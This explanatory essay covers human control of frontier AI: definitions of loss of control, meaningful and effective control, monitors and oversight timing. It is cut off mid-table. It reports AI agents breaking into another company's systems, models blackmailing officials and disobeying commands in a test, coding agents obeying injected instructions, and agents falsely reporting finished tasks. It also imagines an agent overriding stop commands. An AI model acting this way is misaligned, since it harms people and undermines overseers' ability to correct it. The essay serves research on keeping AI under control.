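# Human control of frontier AI: what it requires, how risk thresholds could protect it, and how it could be measured

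## What are frontier AI, human control and loss of control?

Human control of frontier AI is people's ability to direct, constrain and stop the most capable AI systems. Directing a system means giving it a task or changing the one it has. Constraining it means limiting what it can reach and do, and stopping it means ending its activity before it finishes. By the time Apollo Research published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the phrase "loss of control" appeared in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill before the US Senate, the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, and some developers' safety policies. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said a new scientific panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026).

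The phrase "loss of control" is more widely accepted than any one definition of it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often do not first define control.

### Frontier AI and AI agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Which AI counts as particularly capable changes as the technology improves, so a rule that applies to "frontier AI" covers different products each year. A model is the trained program, while a system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions around it. The same model may be harmless in a chat window but hazardous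 in a system that gives it access to a company's passwords.

Most concern about control is about agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body Guterres was describing, defines an AI agent in its *Preliminary Report* as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools available to it. A chatbot returns text that a person can use or ignore, but an agent runs code, browses the web, uses other software and sometimes manages other agents, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

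A standard measure of how much work an agent can do alone is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers first record how long human experts take to complete tasks of very different lengths. They then estimate how an AI model's chance of success varies with the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance equals a chosen level, such as 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

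Twenty-seven hours is how long the task would take a skilled person, more than three working days, not how long it takes the agent. The model succeeds at tasks of this length half the time, and the horizon is shorter at a stricter standard of reliability. Still, a person who hands over a task of that size is no longer approving each step.

### Alignment, control, oversight and security

People often use these four words interchangeably. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend, while a controlled system is one that people can direct, constrain and stop, whatever it pursues.

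Institutions that work on the problem treat alignment and control separately. The UK's AI Security Institute has a team for each, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate. Its control team designs procedures to prevent AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit actions that an automated monitor has flagged. Its alignment team funds research into training methods that reward the behaviour people want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, likewise has separate chapters on building trustworthy systems and on controlling them.

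A system can be misaligned and still be under human control. The House of Lords Library describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a hypothetical company. The models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. This behaviour was misaligned, but the models were still under control, since no real person received the threats and the researchers could end the test.

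Conversely, an AI system can be aligned but uncontrolled, which is easier to miss because nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, an agent might balance supply and demand on an electricity network exactly as the operators want, but act too fast for them to follow and be impossible to disconnect without causing a blackout. The operators are safe as long as its aims match theirs. If they change their minds, or if the match was never as good as it looked, they cannot correct it.

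Open-weight models come close to being a real example. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A model may behave just as its developer intended on the day of release, yet the developer can no longer revoke access, monitor use or intervene against misuse, as the UN panel points out. Anyone running a downloaded copy can still switch that copy off, so control has passed from the developer to many separate users. This fits Chin and colleagues' observation that saying someone is "in control" means little without specifying who, and at what level.

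Oversight means checking and governing a system, through policy or after the fact. An auditor who reads last month's logs exercises oversight, while an operator who can halt an agent mid-task exercises control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises earlier work on "human oversight" and "meaningful human control" for failing to separate the two ideas or define them clearly. The confusion matters in practice because a company can satisfy a demand for oversight with reports and committees and still have nobody able to intervene. Some operators have the opposite problem, with a stop button but no information about when to press it.

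Security is the protection of a system, and of everything it interacts with, against unauthorised access. The UN panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documentation and code repositories that AI coding agents read. The agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. They need not have acquired any bad aim of their own to do this, because they were following instructions from the wrong person. A secure network can also contain a misaligned agent, but containment does not give anyone the ability to steer it.

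### Loss of control

Under the most prominent recent definition, people have lost control of an AI system that acts autonomously when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the first thematic brief by the same UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to serve in a personal capacity. The panel published the brief on 21 September 2026 in response to an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

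Because the definition says "reliably", stopping an agent once, by luck or after a long delay, does not show that people control it. The panel accordingly warns that halting this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. The definition is less clear about whether people must have lost all three abilities or whether losing any one is enough. This matters for the OpenAI agents, which had escaped their constraints although their weights never left OpenAI's own computers. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *on the loose* points out, somebody could eventually have shut them down there. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario more strictly, as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The incident does not meet that definition, and there are many degrees of lost control between the two.

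Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions that researchers had long warned could together lead to loss of control:

- a misaligned goal;
- the capability to pursue it;
- an environment that allows it.

Bengio said that in the summer of 2026 all three conditions came together in a real system. "Goal" here means observable, goal-directed behaviour and doesn't imply a humanlike mind. The list is useful because each condition suggests a different remedy. Better training addresses the goal, withholding dangerous abilities addresses the capability, and network restrictions, monitoring and limited permissions address the environment, where control and security mostly operate.

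The three conditions describe only one route to loss of control. The House of Lords Library distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. The passive kind doesn't require an AI system to have a misaligned goal. People may trust automated decisions too much, find them too fast and opaque to check, or hand over more than they can supervise because their competitors have done so.

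Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, with no mention of control over a machine. Control in this sense has four requirements: people can set and reset their goals, they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, they have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the goals of the various parts of the effort are sufficiently aligned. By this definition, a society could lose control of its food supply through AI disruption alone, without any AI having gained control of it. The panel's definition leaves out this real possibility. But the broader definition also covers much more than AI, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs a narrower definition, and the panel's at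 least concerns a particular system and what people can do about it.

Another objection is that this framing excuses companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI's system did what its makers built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts follow when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces the rules weakly, and they would rather discuss liability. The panel also says the immediate lesson is neglected cybersecurity, so the two sides differ less over the facts than over what to emphasize. The three conditions do not excuse the developer, who trains the model, decides how capable to make it and builds the environment in which it runs.

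The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. The panel also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Tucker and colleagues object that this apparently neutral position still lends support to a contested story about catastrophe, when corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act. Their argument may well be sufficient for assigning blame after an incident, but it does not help anyone decide beforehand how much risk to accept.

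### Hazard, risk and threshold

Engineers used the terms for that decision long before AI. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

For a dam above a town, the hazard is water pouring over the top in a flood. The likelihood is the chance of that happening in a given year, and the severity is the damage it would do. If engineers put the likelihood at 1 in 1,000 and expect 500 deaths if it happens, that is an average of half a death a year. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity. A wider spillway might cut the likelihood to 1 in 10,000, and sirens with an evacuation plan might cut the deaths to 50. The risk that remains with both in place, an average of 0.005 deaths a year, is the residual risk.

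A risk threshold is a limit on risk that somebody sets in advance. If the regulator has set the limit at an average of 0.01 deaths a year, the operator may fill the reservoir when both the spillway and the sirens are in place. Without the sirens, the average would be 0.05, so the operator may not fill it. A rare disaster and a string of small accidents may produce the same average, so a threshold often needs to state likelihood and severity separately.

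Nobody can measure risk directly, so dam operators check the water level daily and open the gates when it reaches a set mark. AI developers similarly use a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards or halt.

The comparison with dams is limited in two ways. First, engineers can estimate likelihood from long records of rainfall and river flow, whereas the UN panel gives no estimate for severe loss of control. Second, water does not search for weaknesses in a dam, as an AI agent might in its safeguards. The usual answer to fallible safeguards is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers so that if one fails the others still hold. Even at a dam, the layers may be less independent than they seem, because one power cut can disable both the gate motors and the sirens. The difficulty is worse with AI, as the UN panel leaves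 open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

### Meaningful, effective and sufficient control

Setting a threshold for loss of control also requires defining the human control that the safeguards protect. One way to define it is to require that control be meaningful, effective and sufficient. Control is meaningful when the system responds to the relevant human reasons and someone who understands the system can answer for what it does. It is effective when it changes what the system does while there is still time to prevent the harm. It is sufficient when it is reliable enough that the remaining risk of losing it is tolerable, given what is at stake.

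Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold. For example, an automatic cut-off that halts an agent within milliseconds and almost never misses is effective, and it may keep the risk very low. But the control is not meaningful if nobody on the staff knows what triggers it or can explain the decisions it lets through.

Suppose an agent books meeting rooms, and a manager who understands it well reads its log every Friday and takes responsibility for its errors. The control is not effective, because a Friday review comes too late to prevent a double booking on Tuesday. It is still sufficient, because the worst that can happen is a dispute over a room.

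In the final example, an engineer is in charge of an agent that can switch parts of a power grid on and off. The engineer understands the agent, answers for it, and has a stop command that works in time 99 times out of 100. That reliability would be more than enough for the room bookings, but if the engineer has to use the command 200 times a year on the grid, it will fail about twice.

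## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. An early example is *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The organisation wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

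The word "meaningful" ruled out the common practice of claiming control because an operator was somewhere in the process. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), a briefing for a UN meeting that November, described a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. No weapon fires without this person, but a wire from the light to the trigger could replace them. Article 36 (2016) based the principle of meaningful human control on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and someone who presses the button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" has no control in any substantive sense.

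Real operators know more than that, but they have related problems. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, they often get too little information and too little time to decide, and the way a system presents its advice can bias them. Giving them full information would take time, and saving time is a major reason armed forces use AI.

### "Control" or "judgment"?

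Governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2014, in UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as a central theme of those talks that still has no agreed definition. The United States criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 instead requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

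A commander can exercise judgment just once, by studying a weapon and an area and then deciding to release the weapon for six hours. Control implies some continuing influence over what the weapon does during those six hours. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute that calls "judgment" a more passive term than "control". The word "appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary. This flexibility is sensible when a ship has seconds to shoot down a missile, but the word sets no minimum.

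In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government used a third wording, "context appropriate human involvement". This phrase alone would not exclude the fire-button arrangement, because the person with the button is involved.

### Tracking and tracing

None of these phrases is specific enough for an engineer to design a system from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They began with the older question of when a person is responsible for their own actions.

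John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for what they do when they have "guidance control", which has two requirements. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that a strong reason to act differently would change what the person does in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so their decision does not meet this requirement. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. A person who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that process by choosing to rely on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but does not meet the second requirement, because the reasons are somebody else's.

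Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. On this view, handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat machines as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to cover machines.

Tracking is their version of responsiveness to reasons. A system tracks when it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target. Two conditional statements must be true:

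- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Meaningful control requires a system whose reports would still be correct if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They apply the same test to reasons, so the system's behaviour would also have to change to match if the people in charge had different reasons. No real system passes in every conceivable case, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

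*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasises whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, intentions and goals, whereas engineering mainly treats control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. The fire button has a perfect causal link to the weapon, but the weapon's behaviour doesn't vary with anything the operator thinks.

Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because the inability traces back to a decision to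 drink. Similarly, an operator who has no time to react may be responsible for having accepted a system that left no time. If the operator could not have discovered the problem, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

It matters that the same person meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The organisation has all the necessary knowledge, but nobody in it both understands the weapon and expects to answer for its use.

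Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, think a human must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders stay in control if they follow NATO's targeting procedure before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller can be far from the effects in space or time, since an earlier decision can settle how a system will respond. But they doubt that commanders following today's procedures would understand an autonomous weapon well enough to satisfy tracing. People can improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if road planners give it a separate lane.

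A person can have meaningful control of a system and still misuse it. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why a court could convict them.

### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a developer can work on. The properties came out of structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, so they are proposals rather than trial results. The paper's examples are automated cars and hiring software that scores video interviews.

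Carmakers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which their automation should work, known as its operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to add moral limits, so that this "moral operational design domain" covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A developer would have to find out which values are at stake for the people affected, write the domain down, and build in constraints that keep the system inside it. Geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, is one such constraint.

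**Compatible representations.** The people and the AI need compatible representations of the task, of who is doing what, and of each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is steering after its software has handed control to the driver, nobody is steering. The developer has to decide what information the people and the AI each need, then design the interface and training to provide it. The developer also needs to test any assumptions about human behaviour built into the software.

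A person's responsibility for an AI system should not exceed their authority over it, and their authority should not exceed their ability to control it. A driver may have full authority to take over from a self-driving car but get only one second's warning, and a manager may have the final say on hiring but only approve the list the software produces. Without enough time, information and training, and a working way to overrule the system, the person in charge is only there to take the blame, so developers must provide all of these.

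**The system's actions should be linked to human decisions.** People who make morally significant decisions about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Anyone who later investigates an outcome should be able to trace it to the decisions that led to it, so the developer has to keep records of design choices and the reasons for them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are stricter than the original tracing condition.

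They consider each property necessary but do not think the four together are sufficient. Each is also a matter of degree, and they leave open how much of each is enough, although researchers have tried to quantify meaningful control in driving. For frontier AI, the design domain is probably the hardest property to define. A car is for driving on roads, but a general-purpose model has no comparable natural limits, so a developer can only define a domain for one deployment at a time.

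### A research agent's week

Suppose an AI company has a monitor, a program that reads the logs of AI agents and flags harmful actions. A researcher tells another agent to spend a week making the monitor catch a larger share of the harmful actions in a test collection while flagging no more than 1% of the harmless ones. The researcher wants the monitor to catch harmful actions in real use.

The agent runs 400 experiments and keeps whichever changes raise the score. By the end of the week the monitor catches 96% of the harmful actions in the collection, up from 80%. Most of those examples came from one simulator, which writes the time in an unusual format. The monitor has learned to look for that format, so it performs worse on real logs than it did before.

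The first step in checking for tracking is to vary the instruction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the researcher had allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless actions, the agent would have kept different versions of the monitor, so it tracks the instruction.

The next step is to vary the facts that matter to the purpose. If a version scoring 90% on the collection would have caught far more harmful actions in real use, the agent would still have discarded it for the version scoring 96%. The agent would make the same choice whether or not the winner worked on real logs, so its choice does not track the purpose. Reviewing the experiments one by one would probably not reveal this, because keeping the higher-scoring version looks justified every time.

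*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a secretary agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader, who is committed to mentoring, would never have endorsed that pattern. The paper distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear closely on a single action, from distal reasons, the plans, values and commitments behind it. An agent can track proximal reasons perfectly and still miss distal ones, such as the leader's commitment to mentoring.

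To check tracing in the monitor example, go through the people who might satisfy it:

| Person | Understands what the new monitor can do? | Expects to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who gave the instruction | No: the winning version combines 60 changes, and the researcher cannot say which ones matter | Only for having set the task |
| Engineers who trained the agent's model | No: they know the model's general abilities but never saw this task | No |
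| Team leader who approves the monitor for use | No: the leader has read a one-page summary that the agent wrote | Yes |

Tracing fails because nobody satisfies both parts. A complete log would show who approved the monitor, but that person did not understand it. The researcher could have stopped the agent at any time that week but had no reason to.

The researcher could satisfy tracing without reading all 400 experiments. They could try the new monitor on fresh logs from real use, remove the changes one at a time to see which produced the gain, and withhold the result until the explanation made sense. That might take several days, which would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

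### Whose reasons, and which ones?

The research example took only the researcher's purpose into account, but the company's managers, its customers and the public also have reasons, and these can conflict. The original theory requires only that the reasons be human. They can belong to designers or legislators as well as to the operator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant.

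One reply is to rank the reasons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a rule from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, under which a system acts on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her automated car and fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes control back because safety is a more distal reason than her wish to drive.

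Under this rule, a machine can overrule its operator and still be under meaningful human control. That may be acceptable in a car with a narrow task and a well-understood safety rule. It is more worrying in a frontier agent, which could ignore a stop command because it judged that stopping would frustrate its user's deeper goals. Developers could design the agent to put stop commands above everything else, but tracking alone does not require them to.

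A related dispute is whether a system should track the reasons people actually have or the reasons they ought to have. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues for the latter, which philosophers call normative reasons. This seems right for the agent that declined the students' meetings, since the leader has a duty to supervise them even when reluctant. Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet many people would not want the car to refuse. A moral design domain could handle this case by stating that the car does not evaluate its passengers' destinations.

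Veluwenkamp also sees a difficulty in his own position. Some normative reasons apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent suffering. If a system tracks only these, its behaviour does not single out any particular person as being in control. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons depend on a person's role. The research leader has a duty to these students because she is their supervisor, so an agent that tracks the duty is tracking her reasons in particular. They concede that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

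Kozlovski's main objection is that even a complete list of the right reasons may not settle what to do. Two patients may have equally defensible but very different claims to a donated organ, with no common unit for comparing them. A system that scores each claim will produce an answer, but its precision is artificial. The system could refer such cases to a person, but if they are as common as Kozlovski thinks, it would do so constantly. For an agent on a week-long task, referring only the choices with large or irreversible consequences seems a reasonable compromise.

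### Can anyone understand a frontier model well enough?

Tracing requires somebody to understand the system, but Kozlovski points out that the theory is vague about how deeply. Knowing how the system usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. In his example, a personnel manager named Herbert rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software that, unknown to him, is biased against Black women. Herbert can explain why he trusted the software but not why it advised rejecting her.

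Better explanations would help, but they have limits. If thousands of variables each contribute slightly to a recommendation, any short list of reasons is misleading. Kozlovski also cites research showing that a language model's written reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The problem predates language models. A contributor to the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (ICRC, 2018) doubted that people could exercise meaningful control over autonomous weapons at all, partly because of the limits of human cognition.

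Defenders of the theory can reply that tracing concerns a system's capabilities and effects, which a person can understand without knowing how the system works internally. Pilots, for example, do not know how every component of an aircraft works, and they rely on engineers and inspectors who have checked it. Santoni de Sio himself has argued that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

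The aircraft comparison only partly supports this reply. Manufacturers test an aircraft for a known range of conditions, but nobody has a full list of what a frontier model can do. A developer can reduce what a person needs to understand by giving the agent a narrower task and fewer permissions. Someone could reasonably claim to understand the possible effects of an agent with access to one dataset and no internet connection, but that claim seems hard to defend for an agent with broad access to a company's systems.

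### Rebuilding both conditions for agents

Baum and colleagues rework tracking and tracing for agents that work over long periods. An agent is of little use if a person must approve every action, but if the person reviews only the overall results, the harm may already have happened. They therefore want people to do more of the oversight before the agent starts, which they call anticipatory oversight. However, setting the terms on which an agent acts is also a way of directing it, and therefore of controlling it.

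The person responsible for the agent writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the research agent, it might look like this:

- **Purposes:** improve the detection of harmful actions in real use, with the test score as evidence of this and not as the goal.
- **Limits of authority:** do not alter the test collection or use any other team's data.
- **Considerations for unclear cases:** prefer a change that the researcher can understand to one that scores slightly higher.
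- **Conditions for handing back control:** pause if the score rises by more than five points in a day, or if results on fresh logs diverge from the test score.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the person reviews all of its work for patterns that no single action would reveal, revises the agenda and starts the next round. Tracking now means that the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. Distal reasons become easier to test because they are written down.

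To support this process, the technology must be able to represent reasons that allow exceptions, keep accurate records that a person has time to read, and put revisions into effect promptly.

Baum and colleagues rely on "strict moral answerability" for tracing. Under this standard, the person who set the agenda owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of their role, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen it, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They do not necessarily deserve blame, since they may be able to justify what happened or offer a good excuse. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the company that supplied the agent must answer too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

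This does more to close the gap in responsibility than the gap in understanding. In the monitor example, the researcher would owe an explanation even if nobody could work out why the new version performed so well. But the original tracing condition was also meant to ensure that someone understood enough to prevent the harm, and a duty to answer for it afterwards does not ensure that.

Revising the agenda after each round also works best when early mistakes are minor and easy to fix. The research leader can apologise to the students and add a line about supervision, but a developer may not get a second round if the first failure is severe and irreversible. For those risks, the agenda would have to be right the first time, or other safeguards would have to contain the agent when the agenda was wrong.

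Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become a ritual that satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. Their account of responsibility covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. They leave for later work the cases where several people share charge or where agents negotiate with one another. They also cite tests in which agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not, which is a serious problem for any method that depends on inspecting records. They judge that current agents do not appear to meet their requirements, and that if high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively without meeting these requirements, developers and users should postpone deploying them.

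## When is human control effective?

A person can understand an AI system, accept responsibility for it and still be unable to stop it from doing harm. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car's alert for the operator to take over came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it. The operator had the authority to take over, but 0.2 seconds was too little time for anyone to do so.

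Other kinds of control are only nominal. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting to a decision in an organisation that ignores objections by default. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, David Manheim and Aidan Homewood describe a case similar to Article 36's fire button, in which a person's job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made.

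### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by when each acts and at what level. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures. It includes limits that people set before a system runs, such as blocking internet access, and intervention while it runs. Oversight works through policy or after the event. It mostly detects and repairs failures or, like legal liability, gives people a reason to prevent future ones.

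Oversight can prevent a harm only if it leads to control. A program that alerts an engineer to unusual behaviour prevents no harm if the engineer cannot intervene. Whether supervision counts as oversight or control also depends on where managers draw the boundaries of a system. Inspectors who reject faulty goods at the end of an automated production line oversee the line, but they are also part of the factory's control over what it ships. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as managers state how the supervision works and what it is for.

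Oversight after the event can be enough when people can undo mistakes cheaply. Banks, for example, sometimes discover a fraudulent payment late but still in time to reverse it. Supervision runs into trouble in four kinds of case:

- **The system is too fast.** Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time. Engineers can still control it, because they know the conditions it will meet and can program its limits in advance.
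- **Nobody can recognise a failure.** When a language model changes the code of a complex program, watching the changes in real time achieves little, because even the program's own developers often don't understand their effects.
- **Nobody can specify the limits.** Control theory requires a known system and enough feedback about its state. An agent with an open-ended task in a changing environment may provide neither.
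- **The damage is permanent.** A later review may prevent a repeat, but it cannot undo the harm.

Frontier AI may also create unforeseen risks, and nobody can design a specific safeguard against those. Manheim and Homewood therefore warn against treating control or oversight as sufficient for many proposed autonomous systems. They are more hopeful about limited, well-understood systems.

### Five levels of maturity

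Saying that "there is a human in the loop" does not show that this person can do anything useful. Manheim and Homewood want developers to argue that their supervision is adequate for each risk, and to state the conditions it depends on and the ways it could fail. They adapted a scale from Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model to grade how well a team does this.

| Level | What the team does |
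|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves risks undefined, or uses supervision without measuring it, and publishes nothing about its process. Any controls amount to "safety-washing". |
| 2 | Publicises some safeguards, but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves key ones unaddressed. |
| 3 | Maps risks and supervision methods correctly and in public, but has no full process that monitors all the important risks. |
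| 4 | Matches safeguards to risks and documents them when it releases the model, but covers only some stages of development or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews. |
| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, including those that developers of similar systems have disclosed, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and prepares for unknown risks. |

The scale mostly grades process and documentation, so a high level does not prove that an operator could stop a particular agent in time. Manheim and Homewood also suggest measuring results by multiplying the coverage, detection and remediation rates. For example, if a monitor covers 90% of an agent's actions and detects 80% of the harmful actions it covers, and staff fix 70% of those detected, the company deals with only about half of all harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504), even though each rate is at least 70%.

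### What the person in charge needs

Sterz and colleagues approach the problem from the overseer's side. They take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and they include intervention in a running system, so their account applies to control as well. In their view, a person is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what effects it has;
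- epistemic access, enough knowledge to see that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Someone who has the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, but may still not bother to do it.

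These conditions are hard to meet for a person who supervises agents. A software engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. If another engineer supervised 20 agents that each took an action every 10 seconds, the agents would take 7,200 actions an hour in total.

A command that halts all 20 agents could give the engineer causal power over the whole group. Blocking a single bad action is harder, because the engineer has to catch it before it takes effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that an override available for only a split second may give the person no causal power at all.

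Epistemic access is the most obvious problem, since nobody can read two actions a second. A filter could show the engineer only the most suspicious 1%, but that would still be 72 actions an hour, or one every 50 seconds, from 20 different tasks. The engineer would also be relying on the filter to choose the right 1%.

Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and finds the work so dull that their mind wanders. More reliable agents make this worse, because the overseer then has good reason to spend the time on something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the overseer may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

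The engineer's intentions may be divided too, because whoever checks the agents also wants the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how an agent's user must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences. Making the engineer accountable could help, but if they have to write a report every time they halt an agent, they may let a doubtful action through.

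Employers can improve oversight by separating the two roles and training overseers on deliberately inserted errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have the right intentions. But even a motivated, well-trained engineer cannot follow 7,200 actions an hour, so employers also have to limit how many agents one person supervises or how much each agent can do.

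### The time condition

Manheim and Homewood note that control fails if harm arrives before the control system can react or, when a person is involved, before that person can understand the problem and respond. This can be turned into a simple test. Start a clock when the agent takes its first harmful step. Somebody has to find out about it, decide what to do, and then do it. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the times add up:

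**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone**

Suppose an AI agent is clearing old files from a company's storage and deletes the customer database by mistake at noon. The company has one backup, which a scheduled program will overwrite at 13:00. An automatic check notices the missing data after 30 minutes. The engineer on duty then spends 60 minutes working out what happened and reaching a manager who can authorise a shutdown of the storage system. The shutdown takes another 10 minutes and finishes at 13:40, which is 40 minutes too late to save the backup.

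Better detection alone would not have saved the database. Even if the check had noticed the deletion instantly, deciding and acting would have taken 70 minutes. The company could make one of three other changes:

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time until the loss is permanent | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 min | 60 min | 10 min | 100 min | 60 min | No |
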